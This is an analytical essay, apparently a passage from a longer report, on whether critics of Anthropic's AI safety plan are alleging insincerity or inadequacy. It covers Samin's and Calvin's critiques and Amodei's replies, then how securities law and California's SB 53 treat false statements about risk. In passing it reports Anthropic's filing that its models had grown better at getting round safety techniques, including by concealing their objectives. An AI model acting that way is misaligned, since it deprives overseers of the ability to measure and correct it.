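When the Center announced the statement, it made the first claim more concrete by accusing Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Those messages are compatible, because a technology can be both dangerous and profitable. They would be evidence of insincerity if Anthropic had described the danger to investors as much smaller than it does to the public, which anyone can check by comparing the texts.

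METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is weaker evidence for the first claim than it seems. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set it against Amodei's calls to slow down. But METR measured progress since October 2025, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace in September 2026, so most of the acceleration came before that call. The finding is good evidence that Anthropic was racing, but it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere in September.

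Constantin reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, told reporters the signatories were all worried by a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That describes motivated reasoning by people who believe what they say. Words like "branding" and "quietly" suggest something more calculating, and at least one reader took them that way. Alvy (2026), in the Spanish blog post *El manifiesto misantrópico*, introduced the statement as a warning about how Anthropic "finge" (pretends) to worry about safety, although the signatories had not said it was pretending.

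The Center described the signatories as a "rare coalition" in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and the founder of the protest group PauseAI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. All of them can sign because they state only that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, not that the warning is true. Those who believe the warning can read the sentence as accusing Anthropic of recklessness, while those who think it is nonsense can read it as accusing the company of hypocrisy.

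The range of signatures is evidence that people who agree on little else distrust Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about the company's safety plan, because the signatories don't agree on what would make an AI company safe. For example, Soares would presumably tell Anthropic to stop building more capable models, while Verdon presumably would not.

### Warnings as marketing

People who dismiss the companies' warnings as marketing also tend to make several charges at once. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's "doomsday fears" conveniently crush his competition. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" in October 2026, as the stock market listing approached. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's talk of risk has brought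 accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

These accusations don't fit together well. Someone who hypes a danger makes it sound bigger than they believe it is, while a doomer, as critics use the word, sincerely believes what they say but is too pessimistic. An executive who wants rules that hurt competitors could be either, or could be right about the danger and also welcome the rules. Evidence that Amodei has feared AI for a decade would count against the charge of hype, but not against the charge that he has been too pessimistic all along.

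The charge that the warnings are marketing also undercuts other criticism of the companies. If the companies invented the danger, a safety plan has little risk to reduce, and a weak plan would be enough. A critic therefore can't consistently argue both that the warnings are invented and that the safeguards are far too weak for the danger.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and signed the statement, made a much more detailed case in an online post. He argued that Anthropic's leaders had misled people, dropped commitments and lobbied against strong regulation, and that staff should treat the company as an ordinary AI developer unless its governance improved.

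One of the strongest parts concerns what Amodei told early supporters. The investor Dustin Moskovitz came away believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. According to Samin, Nishad Singh, another early investor, believed the same. A writer who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022 understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a general aim at the time but never an explicit commitment.

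Samin quotes another commentator's list of possible explanations. Listeners may have read too much into Amodei's words, or he may have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen reassuring but vague words on purpose, or lied. He may also have been confusing himself. The commentator thought it mattered little which of the more serious explanations was true, because each was a reason to be more sceptical of Amodei's next reassurance.

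An investor who only wants to know how far to rely on that reassurance can reasonably take this view. But anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know its cause. If Amodei lied, the remedy is a commitment that outsiders can enforce. If he changed his mind, the company should have announced the change. If he confused himself, someone without his incentives should review such decisions.

Samin's other charges belong to different questions:

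- Former employees said Anthropic's severance agreements had explicitly barred them from criticising the company, and Samin accuses a cofounder of lying about how clear the clauses were. This is a charge of insincerity, and the contracts could help to settle it.
- Directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's mission, might be unable to dismiss the chief executive. The answer may depend on an unpublished agreement with investors. This is about adequacy, and would matter even if every executive were honest.
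- In March 2023 Anthropic said it would act as though AI might be extremely hard to make safe until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology. Even if he was right, a lack of evidence for the pessimistic view is not the evidence against it that Anthropic had said it would need. Samin could call this a failure of compliance, or a sign of bias.

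One commenter objected that readers of Samin's post couldn't easily tell which claims followed from the evidence and which Samin had inferred because they seemed plausible. When Samin asked for examples, the commenter listed several, including the claims that the cofounder Jack Clark "would have known" something and that Anthropic was now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The commenter said the second claim might be true, but the two companies could differ greatly in how they divide staff, computing power or executives' time, and it was unclear whether Samin had checked. The commenter would have preferred a few well-supported claims, and thought the post mostly spread "a miasma of distrust" without establishing that Anthropic had "violated clear and desirable standard X".

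This complaint is fair for some of the charges, but the account of what the early investors understood includes specific people, dates and a model. The commenter also conceded that such a high standard makes criticism harder, and sympathised with Samin's frustration that people trusted Anthropic naively. Another reader praised the post for setting out the evidence explicitly.

### What critics lose

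When a critic rests a case on bad faith, refuting the bad faith seems to clear the plan. Alexander's evidence that some of the warnings are older than the companies makes the marketing charge hard to sustain, but it leaves every safeguard exactly as strong as it was. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's plan is adequate. The reader also thinks that 80% of adequate plans come from sincere companies, and that 70% of inadequate ones do too. Learning that this company is sincere should raise the reader's confidence in its plan to

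(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. The numbers are invented, but sincerity can't raise confidence much if most inadequate plans also have sincere authors. A reader who had heard only about the company's motives could easily move much further.

False charges of bad faith also make staff less willing to listen to critics. Samin wrote the post largely for Anthropic's employees and suggested questions for them to ask themselves and their leaders. Those employees know their own motives better than outsiders do. If a critic wrongly calls them cynical, they have good reason to doubt the critic's other claims, including those about the trust's powers, which they may never have examined. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. But Zarkesh, who thinks his former colleagues are sincere and badly mistaken, can argue that they are mistaken without accusing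 them of bad faith.

A charge about motives can also let a company avoid the technical objection made alongside it. In October 2026, a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the government would ask a court to block such a model, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. He said courts should apply a standard meaningful enough to guard against abuse, but not so high that nobody ever used the power.

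Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that mistakes with the most capable AI may be impossible to undo, so the government has to be able to block first and argue afterwards. He added that the government might see inside a company only through an evaluator the company had picked. These are strong objections to the bill's design. But he also wrote that Anthropic "has to know this", and that it looked like the company was putting its business interests first. Anthropic could answer that part by saying it sincerely fears the abuse of government power, a fear Mowshowitz says he takes seriously too, but this would not settle whether the government should be able to block first.

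Other critics have made arguments that the company can't answer by defending its sincerity. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, objected to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had previously taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, and now thinks it is more like 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. His tone is scornful, but his argument would be just as strong if Amodei were completely sincere. Anthropic could reply directly that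 Amodei called the 14 days a "first small step", and that the 60 to 90 days he has proposed for the whole industry would add up to between 12 and 18 months over six generations. Häggström, who wants the race to stop, could then say why that is still not enough.

Dave Karpf's criticism does not depend on Amodei's sincerity either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, and asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. These incentives are a reason to object to a plan that leaves the decisions to the company. Amodei can point to his proposals for outside evaluators and for governments to help set the pace, which address who should decide.

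### Why critics may still be suspicious

Critics can reply that companies have made it very hard to bring clear, well-documented charges. The public learned what Anthropic's draft bill contained because someone leaked it. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. If severance agreements discourage former employees from speaking, the absence of a proven breach is poor evidence that no breach occurred. Waiting for proof of bad faith may also be the more dangerous choice when a mistake could be catastrophic.

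This is a good argument for demanding access, enforceable rules and outside evaluators, all of which are sensible even if the company is honest. It does not justify telling people that the company is lying, because that accusation needs stronger evidence than a precaution does.

Critics can also say that they don't need a single decisive breach, because a pattern is evidence. Samin asks readers how likely they would be to see all of these events if Anthropic's leaders mainly wanted to win, and how likely if they were trustworthy. That is the right comparison. Suppose there are six incidents, each 1.5 times as likely at an untrustworthy company as at a trustworthy one. None proves much alone. But if they are independent, together they shift the odds by

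1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

so a reader who began at 50% should become about 92% confident that the company is untrustworthy.

The result depends on how the critic built the list. If one lobbying team was behind all six incidents, together they might be little stronger evidence than a single incident, which would raise the reader's confidence only to 60%. If the critic left out four equally strong incidents that point the other way, the reader's confidence should be about 69%. A large company makes thousands of decisions, so both a hostile critic and a loyal employee could compile a long list supporting their view. The pattern is also evidence only about trustworthiness. Someone 92% confident that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy would have good reason to want outside checks, but would still have to examine the safeguards to know whether they work.

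### Calvin's nine acts and Amodei's nine answers

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, also criticised the leaked bill. On 19 October 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. His larger question was what kind of company Anthropic is, and he listed nine reasons for asking it. Mowshowitz gives the full list.

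| Calvin's list | What it puts in question |
|---|---|
| 1. A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Whether Anthropic should be racing |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
| 5. A new Responsible Scaling Policy without the promise to slow or stop alone if Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk | Adequacy |
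| 6. A separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Adequacy |
| 7. A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a "misconfiguration" and not on misaligned goals | Bias or candour |
| 8. The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after a White House accord on AI | Whether Anthropic should be racing |
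| 9. The draft bill, which would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | Adequacy of the proposed law, and motive |

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered on 21 October, in a post that soon had more than 800,000 views. He called Calvin's comments constructive and honest, and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He also said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's theory of change (its account of how its actions lead to the outcome it wants). That theory is the "race to the top", which he said works far better for a company at the frontier.

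He then gave nine examples from the past year of choices that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic commercially:

- It supported California's safety law, SB 53, when that was politically dangerous, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put such strict biological safeguards on its models that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes use this to win customers.
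- It had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".
- It published policy proposals in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- It clashed with the Pentagon.
- It supported export controls on chips.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
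- It published extensive reports on its models and their risks.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

These choices, he wrote, "far outweigh" Calvin's list. They are a strong answer to someone who thinks Anthropic only pretends to care about safety, even if some were smaller sacrifices than others. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, although he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of the choices. But in his first four items, Calvin doesn't accuse anyone of pretending. A company that sincerely believed in the race to the top would design its own chips, buy huge amounts of computing power and use its models to speed up research. Someone who thinks this strategy is dangerous won't be reassured that the company believes in it enough to make sacrifices.

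Weighing the two lists against each other also uses the wrong measure. How much Anthropic gave up by making a choice is evidence of how much its leaders care, but the risk depends on the choice's effects. A company might give up a billion dollars for a small gain in safety, and might greatly increase the danger with a profitable decision it barely thought about.

Some of Amodei's examples are relevant to whether Anthropic's approach works. By delaying Mythos, the company kept a dangerous ability from most users while it improved its safeguards, and showed that it will hold a model back when it judges that it should. But in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay gave defenders useful time, but one company's restraint did not keep the ability scarce for long, because a close equivalent existed elsewhere roughly eight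 months after Anthropic first had it.

Amodei also replied to Calvin's own items. He said that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. This answers a charge of hypocrisy, but not the objection that those activities speed up the race, particularly if they continue. Anthropic's decisions at the end of November to delay its next pretraining run and move researchers to safety work meet that objection much more directly than anything in the October reply.

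Amodei defended the fifth and sixth items, the new policy and the compliance framework, as necessary for flexibility. This does address adequacy, because a fixed rule can force a company to do something foolish in circumstances nobody expected. But Calvin worried that flexibility also lets a company carry on when it should stop. To answer that, Amodei would have to say what now constrains Anthropic in the cases the old promise covered.

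On the last three items, Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have done better and took responsibility, while suggesting that a company which never made such mistakes would be too cautious. That is a reasonable defence of random errors, but all three of these favoured Anthropic. The letter to Congress made an embarrassing incident sound less alarming, the remark about second place justified staying ahead, and the bill would have made it harder for a government to block the company's models. Because Calvin picked the items, they are only weak evidence that Anthropic's mistakes tend to favour it. Amodei could have weakened that evidence further by naming mistakes that had hurt the company.

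The remark about second place is also the most useful item on the list, because it concerns the strategy itself. In his November essay, Amodei describes how hiring drives the race to the top. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. *Two Anthropics* points out that safety frameworks could have spread for other reasons, but Amodei's account of hiring is specific enough to test, since recruits and the rivals' recruiters would know whether it is true.

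But recruits can carry that message from a company in second place. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that is not leading, only less powerfully. If so, a company can work on safety from second place, and Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gains by leading lowers risk more than the faster race raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in second place lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points through its example and raises it by 1 through competition. In first place, it lowers the risk by 3 points and raises it by 2.5. Its example is more powerful in first place, but the net reduction in risk falls from 1 point to 0.5. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company's costly decisions would not reveal them, however many it made.

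### Better than the rivals, and above suspicion

Many people defend Anthropic by comparing it with other AI companies. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* expresses regret for having singled the company out in past criticism, such as the objection that Amodei puts the chance of something like human extinction at around 25% and is building superintelligence anyway. It advises people who are determined to work on AI capabilities to do so at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice, citing among other reasons Anthropic's better safety culture and its willingness to spend money on showing that it cares.

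This comparison is sensible because someone who will work for one of these companies anyway needs to know which is best. It is also a fair answer to critics who treat Anthropic as uniquely bad, but a poor one to Häggström, whose objection applies to every company in the race. Anthropic scored 34% in SaferAI's review of twelve safety frameworks, which was the highest score but still low, so a defender and a critic could both cite it accurately.

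Defenders sometimes treat any mention of money as a personal attack. Some attacks are personal, and Amodei has faced many. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that, during a public quarrel with Nvidia's chief executive in 2025, Amodei denounced an "outrageous lie" about himself and became emotional about his father's death. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a reason to believe that Amodei wants AI's benefits and isn't simply hostile to progress, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's incentives could distort a close decision about releasing a model. Amodei also questions other people's reasons. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he has accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning.

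Pointing out a conflict of interest need not insult anyone. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives, and nobody takes this as a confession of corruption. A company that hears "you have a conflict of interest" as "you are corrupt" will defend its character instead of saying who can overrule it and has no stake in the outcome. This defence is also fragile, because if people trust a safety plan because they admire the executives, one misleading letter to Congress can damage their confidence in safeguards unrelated to the letter.

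### The strongest case on each side

Critics make their strongest case when they assume that everyone at Anthropic means well, because they can then rely on what the company itself says. Anthropic believes that self-improving AI could escape human control, and it has used AI to speed up its own research. It no longer promises to stop alone if it can't show that the risk is low enough, and its leaders make the final decision about what is acceptable. It says that its lead makes other companies safer, but it has not shown that this outweighs the acceleration. Anthropic could answer with a stated limit on risk, an outsider with the power to block a release, or evidence that rivals adopted particular practices because of its example. More proof of good intentions would not answer these critics, who already assume them.

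Anthropic's defenders argue best when they admit that its leaders may be biased and don't claim that its safeguards are enough. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic exists. Its published framework has scored higher than theirs, it has repeatedly given up money or time for safety, and it has let in outside evaluators and asked for laws that would bind it along with everyone else. On this view, the world is better off with Anthropic at or near the frontier, even if the danger remains far too high. To refute this, critics would have to do more than reveal how rich its employees have become. They would have to show that the company adds more risk than it removes, or that some realistic alternative is better.

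Both cases could be right. Mowshowitz says that a company can be the best available and still insufficient, and he thinks people's verdicts on Anthropic depend largely on how hard they expect it to be to make AI safe. If it mainly takes competence and care, he considers Anthropic capable of it once the company fixes some careless operations. If it takes much more than that, he thinks things "look rather grim for everyone", and being the most careful company in the race may not make enough difference.

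## How the law separates dishonest statements from mistaken ones

Unlike a public critic, someone who sues a company over its safety plan has to specify whether the company lied or was simply wrong, because the two claims need different evidence. The leading US case on statements of opinion is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. It concerned a pharmacy company, but it matters to AI developers now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. A California law in force since January 2026 also governs what AI developers may say about catastrophic risk.

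### Opinions in a share offering

Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing home residents. Before a share offering, it filed a registration statement, which describes a company's business and its risks to investors. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. The funds argued that Omnicare was liable because its opinion was wrong, and did not accuse anyone there of lying.

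Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits one that investors need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to defraud them or that they relied on the statement, according to Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11*. An appeals court had accepted the funds' argument and ruled that a company could be liable for an opinion that later proved false, whether or not its executives had believed it, according to Troutman's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions*.

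The Supreme Court threw out that ruling, holding that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact when events prove it wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that an opinion can still make a company liable in other ways.

Anyone who writes "we believe" asserts that they hold the belief, and that assertion is false if they don't. An opinion can also contain an ordinary factual claim. Kagan imagined a chief executive who says she believes the company's televisions have the sharpest picture available because they use a patented technology that rivals lack. If the company has no such technology, the executive has misstated a fact, even if her belief is sincere.

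An honest opinion can also mislead by what it leaves out. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful will probably assume that it asked a lawyer. If it asked nobody, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement misleads investors about the basis for the opinion. But Kagan wrote that investors don't expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion, so it need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior ones approved. A buyer who sues has to identify particular missing facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, which she called "no small task".

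In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015), six justices joined Kagan's opinion, while Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the outcome but wrote separately (Willamette Law Online). Scalia objected to what the Court said about omissions because he thought a speaker who gives an honest opinion should generally decide how much investigation it needs. On his view, a company's basis for its opinion would matter mainly as evidence of whether the opinion was sincere, while on Kagan's, the basis alone can make the company liable.

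### Testing a sentence about safeguards

Suppose an AI company writes in its registration statement, "We believe our safeguards keep catastrophic risk low", and the risk turns out to have been high.

| Ground for suing | What a buyer of the shares has to prove | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The company did not believe that the risk was low | Belief |
| False fact | A factual claim inside the opinion was untrue | Truth of that fact |
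| Omission | The company left out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume | Basis |
| Honest error | The risk was high | Truth of the opinion, which is not enough |

To prove insincerity, the buyer would want something like a message in which the executives who approved the sentence agreed that the risk was high. A public estimate like Amodei's 25% would not prove it, because he was talking about how badly AI in general might go. Someone can expect the whole industry to end in disaster and still think their own company's present safeguards work.

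An insincere opinion can also be true. In a 2017 fraud case against the dental company Align Technology, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a claimant who attacks an opinion as a false statement must prove both that the speaker did not believe it and that it was wrong. If executives said their safeguards would work but privately thought them useless, this kind of claim would therefore fail if the safeguards did work.

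The sentence contains no factual claim about the safeguards beyond the opinion itself. The company could easily add one, such as "because our filters check every request". If engineers then found a gap in the filters, like the eleven-month gap that Anthropic overlooked, the added claim would be false even if everybody had believed it. Good faith would not be a defence for the company, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares would have a defence if they had investigated reasonably and had believed the statement on reasonable grounds.

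The omission ground comes closest to addressing bias. Nobody can sue merely because executives' shareholdings made them optimistic, but a biased inquiry may leave evidence. The company might have run 20 tests and based its opinion on the only one the safeguard passed, or never tested for the most dangerous ability. Investors would probably assume that neither had happened, and a buyer could prove either from the company's records without knowing what anyone wanted to find.

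A claim that a risk is "low" would be hard to challenge on any ground. American courts often dismiss vague corporate optimism as puffery, or talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A figure such as "below one in a thousand" would be much easier to test. The law therefore gives companies some reason to prefer words like "acceptable", which reviewers of their safety plans have criticised for making the plans hard to judge.

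Section 11 also compensates only people who bought the shares, and only for money they lost on them. Someone injured by a dangerous model could not use it to sue over the injury.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The registration statement took effect that day, and Section 11 applies to it as it stood then. Twelve days later, Amodei said that the company's alignment and security were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. A buyer could cite this as evidence of what executives thought on 18 November, but the evidence would be weak because Amodei was setting a standard for models that Anthropic had not yet trained.

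A 1995 law shields many corporate forecasts from such suits if the company attaches suitable warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic still included about 94 pages of warnings in a filing of roughly 300, by Nolan's (2026) count in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

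These warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers advise every company to disclose its risks before an offering. But they make it harder for an investor to complain of hearing only reassurance. Nolan thought the filing's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company going public, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Even if Mowshowitz is right, an investor would still need to name a fact that the filing left out. Amodei's estimate of the danger would be a poor choice, because he had already given it in public.

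The passage on the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research changed twice before the sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one in time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes another addition, that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.
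- On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It dropped the sentence about current models.

The change from "we might miss it" to "we have missed it" matters legally, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it already has. In 2023 the appeals court that decided the Align case revived part of a suit by Facebook's shareholders. Facebook had warned that misuse of user data could harm its business, and the shareholders alleged that the company already knew of such misuse.

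The determination of 10 November is an opinion, and Anthropic gave its basis in the same sentence. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Readers therefore cannot check the forecast. These omissions would help a buyer in court only if they hid something investors would not have guessed, such as the fact that nobody had made a forecast.

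Other parts of the filing are easier to test. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body", which is a statement of intention. The same page states as fact that the trust has general authority to elect and remove directors who will form a majority of the board. If that were wrong, Anthropic's good intentions would not matter. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so investors who care about the trust's power need the details as well as the summary.

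Remarks outside the filing fall under different rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture at the Nasdaq on the day trading began. An investor who sued over such remarks would normally have to use the general ban on securities fraud, which requires proof that the speaker knew the words were misleading or was reckless about whether they were. A court might well call "safety-first" puffery too.

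No official vouched for the filing's statements, and its cover says that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". "Adequacy" here refers to whether investors have enough information, not whether everyone else is safe enough. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus for the public.

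### California's ban on false statements about risk

California's SB 53 is closer to that idea. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also be truthful about whether they are following their published safety frameworks, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

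Legislators then added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Good faith roughly means sincerity, and reasonableness concerns the grounds for the statement. The table shows how the two laws apply to a company that says the risk from its models is low.

| The statement is | Section 11 | SB 53 |
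|---|---|---|
| Honest, reasonable and wrong | No liability for the opinion itself | The exception protects it |
| Honest, unreasonable and wrong | Liability only if it misled investors about its basis | The exception does not protect it |
| Dishonest and wrong | Liability | The exception does not protect it |
| Dishonest but right | Probably no liability for the opinion itself | Not false, though it could still mislead |

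Motivated reasoning matters most in the second row. An executive who wanted to launch a model and sincerely convinced himself to trust its safeguards has acted in good faith, but a court could still find his conclusion unreasonable. It is debatable how far Californian courts will treat a mistaken opinion as a "false statement", and *Omnicare* does not bind them on that because it interprets a federal statute.

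It can also be hard to tell whether a statement is misleading. METR wanted Anthropic's public August report to use clearer wording for the acceleration than "less than" two, but did not accuse the company of breaking the law. Anthropic could defend the phrase as literally correct and sincerely meant. It could also cite Zinner's account that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

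SB 53 covers what developers do as well as what they say. A large developer must "write, implement" and publish a framework, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules even if it never lied about them. But the developer chooses those rules. Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically breach the legal duty to follow the compliance framework. Falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary policy could still be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

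Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue Rijo reports. A finding that the company had misled the public would probably hurt it more than the fine.

A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban discourages candour, because companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. The exception for reasonable statements weakens this objection, and large developers have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. The objection is stronger for voluntary remarks, where a company loses little by staying silent. The ban also applies to exaggerated warnings. Someone who thinks a company invents dangers for publicity could ask the attorney general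 to act, but would need evidence that the warnings were false and that the company either knew this or had no reasonable grounds for them.

The Federal Trade Commission polices both deception and unfair competition. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed an open inquiry by the commission. Because the inquiry could concern either issue, its existence is not evidence that Anthropic misled anyone.

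### New York's version, and plans that are honest but inadequate

New York's attorney general cannot enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect in January 2027. Fines for false statements will then be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* observed, the 2025 bills in California and New York both prohibited false or misleading statements, but New York's legislature passed a version that applied only to developers who made them "knowingly". That word would have protected an executive who sincerely believed something unreasonable, which California's exception does not do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording does not show what standard New York's courts will apply.

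Neither Section 11 nor California's ban makes it unlawful to describe an inadequate plan honestly and reasonably. A company could write that its safeguards leave a 5% chance of catastrophe, explain how it reached that figure, and follow its framework exactly. Many people would find the risk intolerable, but the statement would be neither false nor misleading. People injured by a model might be able to sue for negligence, and a court would then decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. But a lawsuit would be of little use to them if the catastrophe had bankrupted the company.

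Lawmakers have tried to regulate the risk itself. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar ban. Under such a rule, an executive's sincere belief in the safeguards would not be enough to comply. A court would have to examine the safeguards and decide how much risk is unreasonable, which companies seldom specify in their own plans.

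## One policy change put to all three questions

Until February 2026, Anthropic's own plan contained a rule close to the one Newsom vetoed for California. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that promise, which is one of the ways Ruthenis had suspected a company would handle an inconvenient plan.

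### What Anthropic changed

Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a matching standard of safeguards. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, the company would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

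In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version.

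Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
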